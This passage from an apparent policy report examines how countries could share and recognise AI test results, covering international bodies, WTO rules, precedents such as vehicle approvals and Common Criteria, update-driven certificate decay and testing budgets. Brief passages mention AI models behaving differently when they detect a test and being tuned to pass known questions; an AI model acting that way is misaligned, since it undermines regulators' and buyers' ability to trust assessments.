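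In an early response to the HUDERIA proposal, ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that study technology and civil rights, warned that it could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". An Australian government pilot of a different method shows how this could happen. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that officials began extended assessments of 14 uses of AI, but none completed the legal review and only a handful went through the formal internal review. Some teams may have had no need to finish, because the pilot required a full assessment only for uses rated medium or high risk. Still, a general method needs legal review to suit a particular country, and that review is evidently easy to put off.

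The Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 to address the shortage of skills by training officials, developers and buyers. The first participants came from four continents. The Academy does not accredit assessors, so a hospital or housing office cannot use attendance as proof of competence.

### Company reports and joint tests

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. Several non-members, including Brazil and Egypt, have since signed up to them. The principles are voluntary and call for AI that respects human rights and democratic values, with safeguards appropriate to the context.

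In October 2023, the G7 countries built on these principles with their own guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code asks companies to find and reduce risks before and after release, using internal and independent testing. This work is known as the Hiroshima AI Process, after the city where G7 leaders met that year.

The OECD runs a reporting framework for the process, in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers, so a buyer in Nairobi can compare what two companies say about their testing. But the companies describe their own work, and a common questionnaire does not make their tests comparable. One company might test in 40 languages and another in two, with different prompts and graders.

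Several companies pledged at India's summit to improve multilingual and contextual evaluations, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. This pledge is also voluntary, but it is more specific to language.

The Network's members test models together, which the OECD and UNESCO do not do. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the Network in November 2024 and gave it its present name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator.

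The new name fits what the members do, which is compare methods and publish advice. The Network cannot order a company to submit a model, and its members have not agreed to accept each other's results. It has done more practical work on testing across languages, including the ten-language exercise, than the other bodies described here. But Kenya is its only African member, and it has none in Latin America or South Asia. A Brazilian or Indian regulator can use the published methods but has no vote on what the Network tests next.

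### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025, the UN General Assembly established two bodies that governments had promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss policy.

The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Dickinson's *AI explained* describes their role as scientific, not regulatory. According to the United Nations (2026), their work covers seven areas, one of which includes cultural and individual flourishing. They plan to publish their first full report in 2027, with shorter briefings on particular subjects.

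A panel like this can be useful even without the power to enforce its findings. Its preliminary report brought the medical translation errors in Tigrinya to the attention of governments that might never have read the original study. It could also warn governments when a popular test does not work in their languages. However, it reviews evidence about AI in general and does not certify products, so it cannot tell a Kenyan hospital whether to buy a particular product.

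The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN scheduled the Dialogue's first session for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The plan was to present the findings to governments there, and more than 30 panel members were due to attend. The second session is set for New York in May 2027.

RPC describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The Dialogue has no authority to set test requirements. Its main advantage over the G7 or the Network is that countries from the group of 118 can take part from the beginning. But its meetings are ten months apart, which is a long time when companies can update a model every week.

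### The new organisation in Shanghai

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) confirms that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, also lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders.

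Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to at least 37. Several signatories, such as Laos, Togo and Sudan, belong to neither the OECD nor the Network, so the organisation could reach countries that earlier initiatives left out. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, which suggests that governments need not see the two as alternatives.

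The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The ministry says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. The ministry's announcement includes no programme for testing AI systems or recognising certificates, and nothing about language or culture. A body led by China might interpret "safe" differently from one led by the United States, because the two governments treat political content differently.

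### Regional work in South-East Asia and Africa

ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and added guidance on generative AI in 2025. The guide advises companies to test and monitor their systems and includes a template for assessing risks, but it does not create a regional certificate. Singapore's red-teaming challenges, which brought together specialists from several ASEAN countries, have done more to show how models behave in the region's languages.

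The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 to encourage governments to develop their own rules, skills and data, and to build AI that suits African needs. The strategy is a plan for national and regional action, and companies cannot yet submit products to the African Union for testing. Regional bodies are a promising way for countries to share the cost of testing AI in languages that cross borders, such as Swahili, though each country would still have to check answers about its own law.

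### Whether any body covers all five parts

None of the global bodies covers all five parts of an international framework (the columns of the table below). Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, but it has no common tests. The Network has joint tests but only ten members. The Council of Europe's convention will bind its parties once it is in force, but it lets them decide how to test. Oweke's criticism is therefore fairly sound, although it undervalues the practical work on methods.

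The European Union is the strongest counterexample. Its AI Act sets common requirements for high-risk systems, including that their data suit the place where people will use them. Companies can sell a compliant system throughout the EU and must monitor it afterwards. The Act also provides for independent assessors in some cases.

On paper, the EU has something for each part. But companies can assess many high-risk systems themselves, and the standards they need are late. The arrangement also depends on a shared body of law and courts that most other groups of countries lack. A hospital in Mozambique may benefit if a supplier improves its product for Europe, but the Act does not require anyone to check that the product works in Mozambique.

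In the table, "partly" means that a body has guidance or a limited arrangement for that part, even if governments have not yet put it into effect.

| Body or instrument | Requirements that allow for local differences | Comparable tests | Competent assessors | Acceptance of results abroad | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Partly: broad principles | No: shared questions only | No | No | Partly: voluntary reassessment |
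| Council of Europe convention and HUDERIA | Partly: common duties, national laws | No: teams choose their scoring | Partly: training only | No | Partly: convention not in force |
| OECD and G7 | Partly: broad principles | No: shared reporting only | No | No | Partly: voluntary code |
| The Network | No | Partly: joint tests and guidance | Partly: shared expertise | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No |
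| World AI Cooperation Organization | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| ASEAN | Partly: voluntary guide | No | No | No | Partly: voluntary guide |
| African Union | Partly: continental strategy | No | No | No | No |
| European Union | Partly: common law, local data | Partly: standards delayed | Partly: some systems only | Yes, within the EU | Partly: duties being phased in |

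## When one country accepts another's test results

Outside the European Union, no agreement covering AI in general requires a country to accept tests done abroad. Countries do accept foreign results for cars, medical devices and computer security products, under arrangements that differ in what each government must accept without checking for itself.

### Four ways to avoid repeating a test

Suppose a South Korean company makes a smoke detector that recognises smoke with a camera and an AI model, and wants to sell it in Chile. Chilean law requires an alarm within 60 seconds in at least 95% of test fires. A full round of tests costs $40,000.

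If Chile and South Korea adopt identical rules, the company needs only one design. Chile could still insist on doing its own tests of the detector, because identical rules do not oblige it to accept another country's results. It would also have to trust that the rules suit Chilean homes, including those where wood stoves let a little smoke into the room.

Chile could instead keep its own rule and accept South Korea's as equivalent, meaning that South Korea's rule achieves the same aim. South Korea might allow 75 seconds but require detection of 98% of fires. The company again avoids a second design, and the governments avoid years of negotiating a common text. But Chile has to trust South Korean officials' judgement that catching more fires is worth a slower alarm.

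Chile could also keep its own rule and let a laboratory in Seoul test the detector against it. The company must still satisfy both countries' rules, but it avoids much of the second round of tests because the laboratory can time the same fires for both. Chile has to trust the laboratory's skill and honesty, but not South Korean law. Most mutual recognition agreements work this way in both directions.

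If the accreditation bodies of Chile and South Korea belong to the same international arrangement, each treats the other's decisions as equal to its own. This gives Chile a reason to trust the laboratory. Chile need not send inspectors to Seoul, and instead relies on South Korea's accreditation body to have inspected the laboratory properly. Chile's regulator can still refuse the laboratory's report unless a law or another agreement requires the regulator to accept it.

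The savings grow with the number of countries. Separate tests in 20 countries would cost the company 800,000 dollars. But those countries would have to negotiate 190 agreements to cover every pair, so governments often prefer a single agreement that others can join.

### What the WTO agreement requires

Most trading countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* limits how they may use product rules and tests to keep out imports.

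Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. The agreement gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples of good reasons to depart from a standard. The examples don't include language or custom, but the list is not exhaustive. India could argue, for instance, that a bias-testing standard that omits caste is inappropriate for protecting Dalits. A rule that follows an international standard for a purpose such as protecting health is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. AI standards may therefore influence national law more than their voluntary status suggests.

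The agreement asks much less of governments on equivalence. Article 2.7 requires only "positive consideration" of accepting another country's different rules.

Article 6.1, on test results, is stronger. Governments must accept the results of foreign assessment procedures whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give as much assurance as their own. They may first ask for evidence of lasting technical competence, such as accreditation, and may limit acceptance to results from bodies the exporting country has designated. Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but does not require them to conclude any. The importing country can carry out reasonable spot checks.

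The committee that oversees the agreement has listed several practical approaches, including mutual recognition agreements, one-sided acceptance of foreign results and the manufacturer's own declaration. The WTO (2014) reprinted the list in a handbook. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, the committee noted in its March 2024 guidelines that international accreditation arrangements can support the acceptance of results abroad.

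It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The agreement covers only products, and while a smoke detector is a product, a chatbot that people use through a website looks more like a service. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the Korean trade official 고 (2026) argues that negotiators designed the agreement for tangible goods that stay the same, whereas AI keeps changing and mixes goods with services. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) records that governments have nevertheless notified some AI rules to the WTO committee, so they evidently consider the agreement relevant to at least part of the field. The agreement excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it would not cover a health ministry's demand for Tigrinya tests before it buys a translation system.

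Digital trade agreements have not created a duty to accept foreign AI tests. Da Fonseca Azevedo found five with AI provisions in 2024, most of which encourage cooperation on frameworks for trustworthy use. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest and mentions opportunities for collaborative testing. But two governments can test a model together and still each require a separate test before a company may sell it. Later agreements do not appear to have created a duty to accept foreign tests either.

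### How accreditation crosses borders

ILAC used to manage international recognition of accreditation for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the IAF did so for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and launched its own recognition arrangement the same day. The new organisation covers all areas of conformity assessment, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation* by ANAB, an American accreditation body.

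Under this system, accreditation bodies examine one another. Evaluators from several countries visit a national body, watch its staff assess laboratories and check that it follows the international standard for such work. If it passes, the other members treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). Governments can support or ignore this aim, since the members are accreditation bodies and cannot change a country's import rules.

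An accreditation also covers only certain kinds of work, so a laboratory accredited for electrical safety has not shown that it can judge a Swahili chatbot. The new arrangement can help certificates for AI management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, gain acceptance in other countries, but it cannot provide the missing test for the chatbot itself. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium of accreditation, testing and standards bodies, lists harmonised AI testing and mutual recognition of AI certifications among the group's ambitions, so neither is yet in place.

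### Article 39 of the EU AI Act and the UNECE declaration

The EU's AI Act requires organisations called notified bodies to independently assess some high-risk systems. Article 39 lets an assessment body outside the EU do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements, such as independence and competence, or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Nairobi could assess a Kenyan company's system for sale in Europe. The laboratory would apply EU law, so the EU would not have to accept Kenya's rules. The article doesn't settle whether Kenya would accept European assessments in return.

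The EU does not appear to have made any agreement under Article 39 by December 2026. Its older mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, among others, cover only listed kinds of product, so the parties would have to negotiate an addition for the AI Act. The benefit would be limited at first because the Act lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves.

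Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. When the EU's new medical device law took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its recognition agreement with Switzerland because of a wider political dispute. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU to keep selling there, although their laboratories were no less competent than before. An AI agreement would need frequent updates because AI law is new and still changing, and governments could disagree over each one.

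The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members include the United States and Canada, has proposed a looser arrangement. Its declaration on products with embedded AI, such as consumer electronics, medical devices and industrial machinery, builds on a common regulatory arrangement that covers risk assessment, conformity assessment, market surveillance and human oversight of high-risk products. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, dates the common arrangement to 30 October 2024.

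Governments that use the arrangement are supposed to align their rules and move towards mutual recognition, but they are not bound to do so. UNECE planned to invite them to try it on medical devices, electrical appliances or toys. The arrangement would suit the smoke detector better than a general chatbot, because a regulator can define what a smoke detector is for and buy a sample in a shop.

### Three precedents

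The three arrangements below have each lasted long enough to show what countries will accept from one another and what they prefer to keep.

| Arrangement | Members | What they accept | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle agreement of 1958 | 62 parties in June 2026 | Approvals under the regulations they apply | Choice of regulations, traffic law |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States | Audits of manufacturers' quality management | Permission to sell each device |
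| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | About 30 countries | Certificates from security evaluations up to a set depth | Purchasing rules, national security exceptions |

### Vehicle approval since 1958

A manufacturer seeking approval for a headlamp under the 1958 agreement can submit it to the authority of any party that applies the relevant UN regulation and issues approvals. A technical service tests the headlamp, and if it passes, the authority approves the type. The manufacturer must then make every headlamp of that type identical to the approved one. Under the text published by the United Nations (2016), other parties that apply the regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking".

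A country may keep its own law, but it must accept the UN approval as an alternative to the relevant part of that law. Each country also chooses which regulations to apply, so the number of parties to the agreement overstates how much they recognise. Andorra accepted eight regulations when it joined in 2023, and Viet Nam joined that year without accepting any, according to the United Nations treaty record. The braking regulation has 46 parties, fewer than the agreement itself, also according to a United Nations record.

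Under the agreement, a country that finds a faulty product tells the authority that approved it, and that authority must have the fault corrected. If the product breaks a technical requirement, other countries may ban its sale in the meantime. If the manufacturer has not fixed the fault within three months, the approving authority must withdraw the approval. This deadline can be extended to six months if no country applying the regulation objects.

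The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government checks afterwards. All three countries take part in a separate 1998 agreement, under which parties write global technical regulations together but do not recognise one another's approvals. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting a regulation, but can decline if it gives the reason in writing.

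The Volkswagen scandal shows how mutual recognition can spread a bad approval. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had approved such cars under EU rules that also require countries to accept each other's approvals. Researchers had uncovered the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. The cars closely resemble AI models that behave differently when they detect a test, although Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception and a model may learn it in training.

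### The new rules for automated driving

The UN vehicle forum has now tried to extend this system to software that drives. On 24 June 2026, it adopted matching rules for automated driving under both agreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session records, lists 12 parties that supported the rules under the 1998 agreement, including China, the EU and the United States.

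The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties do so. This is later than the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* states that parties' driverless cars could then be sold in one another's markets "without further controls", but this holds only between parties that apply the regulation.

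Regulation 185, which covers self-driving cars, is the closest existing equivalent to a recognition agreement for AI systems. The cars must drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep reporting on how the cars perform after sale. They must also submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements for manufacturers than on strict test methods with a pass mark.

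A country that accepts an approval under these rules is therefore trusting another authority's judgement of an argument, which is harder to check than a stopping distance in metres. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that only receive approvals, and the United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to countries that grant them (GlobalAutoRegs). Limiting the requirements in this way makes it easier for countries with few specialists to take part, but leaves them less able to notice a poor decision.

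Traffic law is the clearest limit on accepting another country's test results. A headlamp works the same way in Thailand and Norway, but a self-driving car has to obey local rules. A proposal for the older UN regulation on automated lane keeping would require manufacturers to summarise how they assessed and tested the system against traffic rules in each territory where drivers can switch it on. The approving authority would have to notify the receiving authorities at least 30 days before granting approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two industry associations oppose compulsory advance notice but would share the documents during the approval process. The same problem would arise for a legal chatbot, where every answer about eviction or copyright might depend on local law.

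Countries can also add requirements. In January, China told the forum that its regulation would build on the draft global rules with more detailed provisions. The United States had asked for public comments on the draft, and in July it began consulting on voluntary guidance, with comments due by July 2027. A common text can therefore lead to quite different national systems if countries don't have to recognise each other's test results.

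Some technical questions are still open. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the European Commission listed mutual recognition of safety management certificates among the possible amendments. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing an action. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what such a system did or find out why it crashed (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance meant to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way was still a proposal in September. The international motoring federation, FIA, supports the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

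### One audit for five medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program began as a pilot in 2014 and has run fully since 2017. An auditor visits the manufacturer once and checks its quality management against the international standard ISO 13485 and the requirements of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. The five countries can have different rules because the auditor follows a common list of tasks with national additions, such as how quickly the company must report an injury to each regulator.

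The regulators assess the auditing organisations themselves and share the reports. Auditors grade each fault on a common scale from 1 to 5 and must warn the regulators within five working days if they find a very serious one. After the first audit, they return every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

Each regulator decides what to do with the report. Canada has required a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices since January 2019, and small manufacturers complained about the cost. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. All five regulators still decide for themselves whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. The EU only observes the programme.

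Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the audit does not establish that a company's product works. Even a long series of audits can miss fraud. In an earlier European case, a German certifier repeatedly audited the French company Poly Implant Prothèse without discovering that it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The company sold the implants in dozens of countries before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

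This precedent is still useful for AI because it deals openly with national differences. A joint audit of an AI developer could have a common core and a Kenyan, Indian or Canadian supplement. But the differences in the medical programme mostly concern procedures and reporting, which an auditor can learn from a manual. An Indian supplement on caste would also need people who can recognise caste insults.

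### Common Criteria and computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against it, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

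Evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level does not mean that the product has more security features. A vendor could get a firewall certified on the assumption that nobody inside the building is hostile, and a buyer who read only the level would not know about that assumption.

Some members of the recognition arrangement issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. The issuing bodies periodically observe one another's work. Members first agreed to recognise certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut the general limit to level 2 because deeper evaluations depended too much on each laboratory's judgement to be comparable. They kept recognition up to level 4 for products that follow a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and vendors write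 together for one type of product.

The members kept trusting the results they could reproduce and asked for a more specific common test before trusting deeper ones. AI testers are in a similar position. A shared profile for appointment-booking chatbots might produce comparable results where a general examination of "trustworthiness" would not.

Certified products can still have serious faults. In 2017, Czech researchers showed that a flaw in Infineon's security chips let attackers work out some secret encryption keys from the public ones. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels higher than the worldwide arrangement recognises. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained them, and Estonia suspended the affected cards' digital certificates until cardholders updated them. Estonia could act quickly because it could disable the certificates remotely, without waiting for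 the country that had certified the chip.

### Do the same conditions exist for AI?

These arrangements all depend on knowing which product the assessor examined. An approved headlamp has a type number, and a Common Criteria certificate lists a version and a configuration. An AI company can also give each model a version number, but a deployed system's behaviour may change with its instructions, its search results or the documents that a customer, such as a hospital, connects to it. The number would have to identify all of these, and the customer may control some of them. The assessed system is easiest to identify when the AI is inside a physical product and hardest when it is a general chatbot.

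Assessors also need agreed measures. A laboratory can measure a smoke alarm's response time in seconds, but in the Network's pilot even a school mathematics test gave clearly different scores for the same model until the institutes compared their software. Agreement seems achievable for simple tests but is much further off for fairness or respect for local custom. The world's measurement institutes were still preparing an overview of AI regulation in April 2026, according to OIML's *Examples of international activities* (2026). Faveri and colleagues, who studied earlier efforts in fields such as nanotechnology and telecommunications, list early agreement on definitions and measurement among their lessons.

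Automated driving is a partial exception, because governments have adopted recognition rules without a strict pass mark. But driving is one task, crashes are fairly easy to count, and the standard of competent human driving at least gives authorities a common reference. Authorities have no comparable reference for a chatbot that people use for help with taxes, medical questions and grief.

Trust in assessors is partly a technical matter, which accreditation can help with once there is a test to accredit, but it also depends on incentives. A manufacturer can choose where to apply, so authorities may compete for business by being lenient. If 30 authorities could each approve a product for all the others, and each had a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in a year, the chance that at least one did so would be 26%, assuming their mistakes were independent. The risk would be higher if companies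 sought out the weakest authority. Governments that accept this risk for headlamps may refuse to take it for AI if they distrust each other on security.

Withdrawing approval is easier for some AI systems than for any physical product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off everywhere within minutes. If anyone can download the model, however, withdrawing the certificate stops new official purchases but does not remove existing copies. The vehicle agreement's three-month limit would also be too long for a model that changes every week, since the company could release about 13 versions in that time. Someone in the receiving country also has to notice the fault first, and a wrong translation into Tigrinya is much harder to notice than a car that cannot brake.

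### Whether certificates can keep up with weekly updates

The most common objection to certifying AI is that the certificate describes last month's system. Let p be the chance that an update breaks something the assessor approved. If the chance is the same each time and the updates are independent, the probability that the approved properties all survive n updates is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With weekly updates and p at 1%, the certificate has a 59% chance of still being accurate after a year. At 2%, the chance falls to 35%. Nobody knows the value of p, and it probably differs between a corrected spelling mistake and a new model. But even a careful developer could end the year with a misleading certificate.

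Regulators already have ways to handle products that change. WTO rules limit reassessment of a changed product to what is necessary to decide whether it still complies. Under Common Criteria, a vendor can describe a small change and have the certificate extended without a full evaluation, while a major change requires more testing. UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to check whether a software update affects an approved feature before installing it.

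For AI, regulators can approve some changes in advance. The FDA lets medical device companies submit a plan that states which parts of a model they intend to change, how they will test each change and what result it must reach. Once the FDA approves the plan, companies can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly allows a system that keeps learning to change in ways its provider specified at the first assessment, but requires a new assessment after a substantial modification outside those limits.

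It is hard to know which changes to an AI system are small. When a manufacturer gives a kettle a new handle, the laboratory can test just the handle, but retraining a language model to write better code could also alter how it refuses requests in Telugu, which a coding test would miss. Assessors would therefore have to repeat a broad set of tests after each retraining, including some that seem unrelated to the change.

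Defenders of certification reply that computers can run such tests after every update. This is convincing for questions with fixed answers, such as arithmetic, and for measuring speed or the rate of software failures. It is less convincing for judgements about safety and custom, because the model judge in the Network's ten-language exercise missed about half of the unacceptable Japanese answers. Human review would cost more. Reading 400 answers in each of ten languages every week, at two minutes an answer, would take about 6,900 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. A large developer could afford that for its main model, but the makers of thousands of small products built on the model could not each do the same.

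Continuous tests also need to be somewhat independent of the developer. A developer that runs the tests and knows the questions may tune the model to pass them without improving anything else. An outside assessor could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but would need lasting access to the system. Foreign regulators would also need to see the results soon enough to act. The driving rules combine an initial assessment with later monitoring, which is a reasonable model as long as failures in ordinary use are reported to the authority that can withdraw the approval.

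A buyer, such as a hospital, can ask the supplier to keep an approved version of an AI system unchanged until someone has tested the next one. This makes the system's behaviour more predictable but may delay security fixes, so the contract should allow urgent fixes and require a quick local test after each one.

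## Who has the money, skills and access to test AI systems

Even a country that accepts foreign test results needs some ability to test AI for itself, if only to check a chatbot's answers about local law or repeat a few tests after an update. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to know whether an American company's medical chatbot gives safe advice in Swahili. The ministry would need access to the chatbot, computing power, test data in Swahili, trained people and legal authority over the company.

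### What it takes to test an imported system

Testers with an ordinary account can send a model questions and read its answers, which is enough to catch a dangerous reply about malaria. But researchers may need to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it is being deceptive. The United Nations panel says outsiders can do this with closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Government experts also see mainly the test data that developers choose to share.

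Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to examine. The ministry could run one on its own computers without sending patients' data abroad, and the developer could not cut off access. But a company's chatbot may have instructions and filters that the downloaded model lacks, so the ministry would still have to test the chatbot.

Computing power matters most when testers run the model themselves. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Testers in countries with less computing power are not as disadvantaged as these shares would indicate, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Dias estimates that a medium or large model needs at least four to eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Her estimate is only a rough guide because her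 example is a benchmark of hardware speed.

The ministry also needs questions in Swahili, with answers that follow Tanzanian medical guidelines. It needs a programmer to run the test, a doctor who reads Swahili to judge the system's answers and someone who knows enough statistics to interpret the results.

A health ministry without legal authority can refuse to buy a chatbot, but it cannot make the company hand over documents or stop patients from using the chatbot at home. Most developing countries have no law that specifically requires AI assurance. Brazil's proposed AI law would require risk assessments and let regulators accredit assessors.

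### Twenty interviews in three regions

The most direct evidence about what developing countries lack comes from Dias's brief for Partnership on AI, published in February 2026. She drew on interviews with 20 people who work in AI assurance in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, including people from civil society, assurance firms and universities. She also used published research and consulted the organisation's working group, whose members come from non-profits, the British government, and companies such as Microsoft and Mastercard.

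Many interviewees saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. One said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. Skilled people also often emigrate for better pay. Another interviewee said that AI assurance in these regions is carried out mainly by companies with foreign clients, because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. A Vietnamese company might therefore know more about whether its product meets European requirements than about how well it suits users in Hanoi.

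The brief's twenty interviews can identify obstacles but cannot show how common they are. It does not say how many interviewees came from each region or how many mentioned each problem. Interviewees who work in assurance also stand to gain if governments spend more on it. But the finding about expertise does not depend on the interviews alone. The United Nations panel also concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

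### The cost of a large test and a small one

Dias uses Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford University researchers first published in 2022, to show how much money and computing power testing can take. The researchers tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, using seven measures that included accuracy, bias and toxicity. This took about 17.4 million queries. They paid $38,001 to use the closed models and needed an estimated 19,500 GPU-hours to run the open ones. A laboratory with eight GPUs would need to run them day and night for about 102 days.

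The models in that test are now obsolete, and its cost is a poor guide to current prices. Many tests have also become more complicated. The United Nations panel notes that building realistic environments where AI systems carry out tasks costs more than building a knowledge quiz.

A country can learn something useful from a smaller test than HELM. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry already has 500 good questions in Swahili and puts them to four chatbots. If two doctors each spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 answers, the review will take 200 hours of their time and cost $6,000 at $30 an hour. A health ministry could probably afford that once. Doing it every month in ten languages would cost $720,000 a year, plus the cost of writing new questions.

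### What governments spend on AI safety bodies

The budget figures in Dias's brief suggest a huge gap between rich and developing countries, though some of the figures measure different things. She lists initial allocations of about $2 million for India and $7 million for Brazil, and 2025 figures of $82 million for the United States, $65 million for the United Kingdom, $51 million for the EU and $36.5 million for Canada.

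The American figure comes from a budget request in which NIST (2024) asked Congress for $82.7 million for all its work on AI research, standards and testing, including $35 million in existing funding and a $47.7 million increase. The US safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is only one part of NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the later agreement for fiscal 2026, which provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

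Canada's AI safety institute has a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about 7.3 million US dollars a year at the brief's exchange rate, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The country's June 2026 AI strategy also lists $50 million for the institute, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026), but this may be the same money.

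*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the UK institute's budget at about £50 million a year. Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) has since published a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and plans for £60 million a year until 2029/30.

| Country | Figure in Dias's brief | What it refers to | Later or annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
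| United States | $82 million | Request for all of NIST's AI work | Up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026 |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | Approximate annual budget | £60 million a year planned |
| Canada | $36.5 million | Five-year budget | About $7.3 million a year |
| Brazil | $7 million | Initial allocation, period not stated | None found |
| India | $2 million | Initial allocation, period not stated | None found |

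The United Kingdom is the exception in the corrected figures. Its institute has several times as much money as the American centre, and Canada's annual budget is close to Brazil's initial allocation. Dias cites no separate source for the Indian and Brazilian figures, so ranking those countries would be unwise. In October 2024, CSIS found that most safety institutes had about $10 million a year and that the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people. An institute of that size is a more realistic target for a middle-income country than one with the British budget, although a very poor country would struggle to justify even $10 million.

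These bodies also concentrate on the most advanced models, so their budgets are a poor measure of how much a country spends on checking ordinary products. A well-funded national institute may never test the hiring tool that a local company buys.

### Rules that keep data in the country

Data-localisation rules, which require organisations to keep certain data inside a country, can protect citizens. But they also make it harder to assemble test data from several countries, even for testers who have money.

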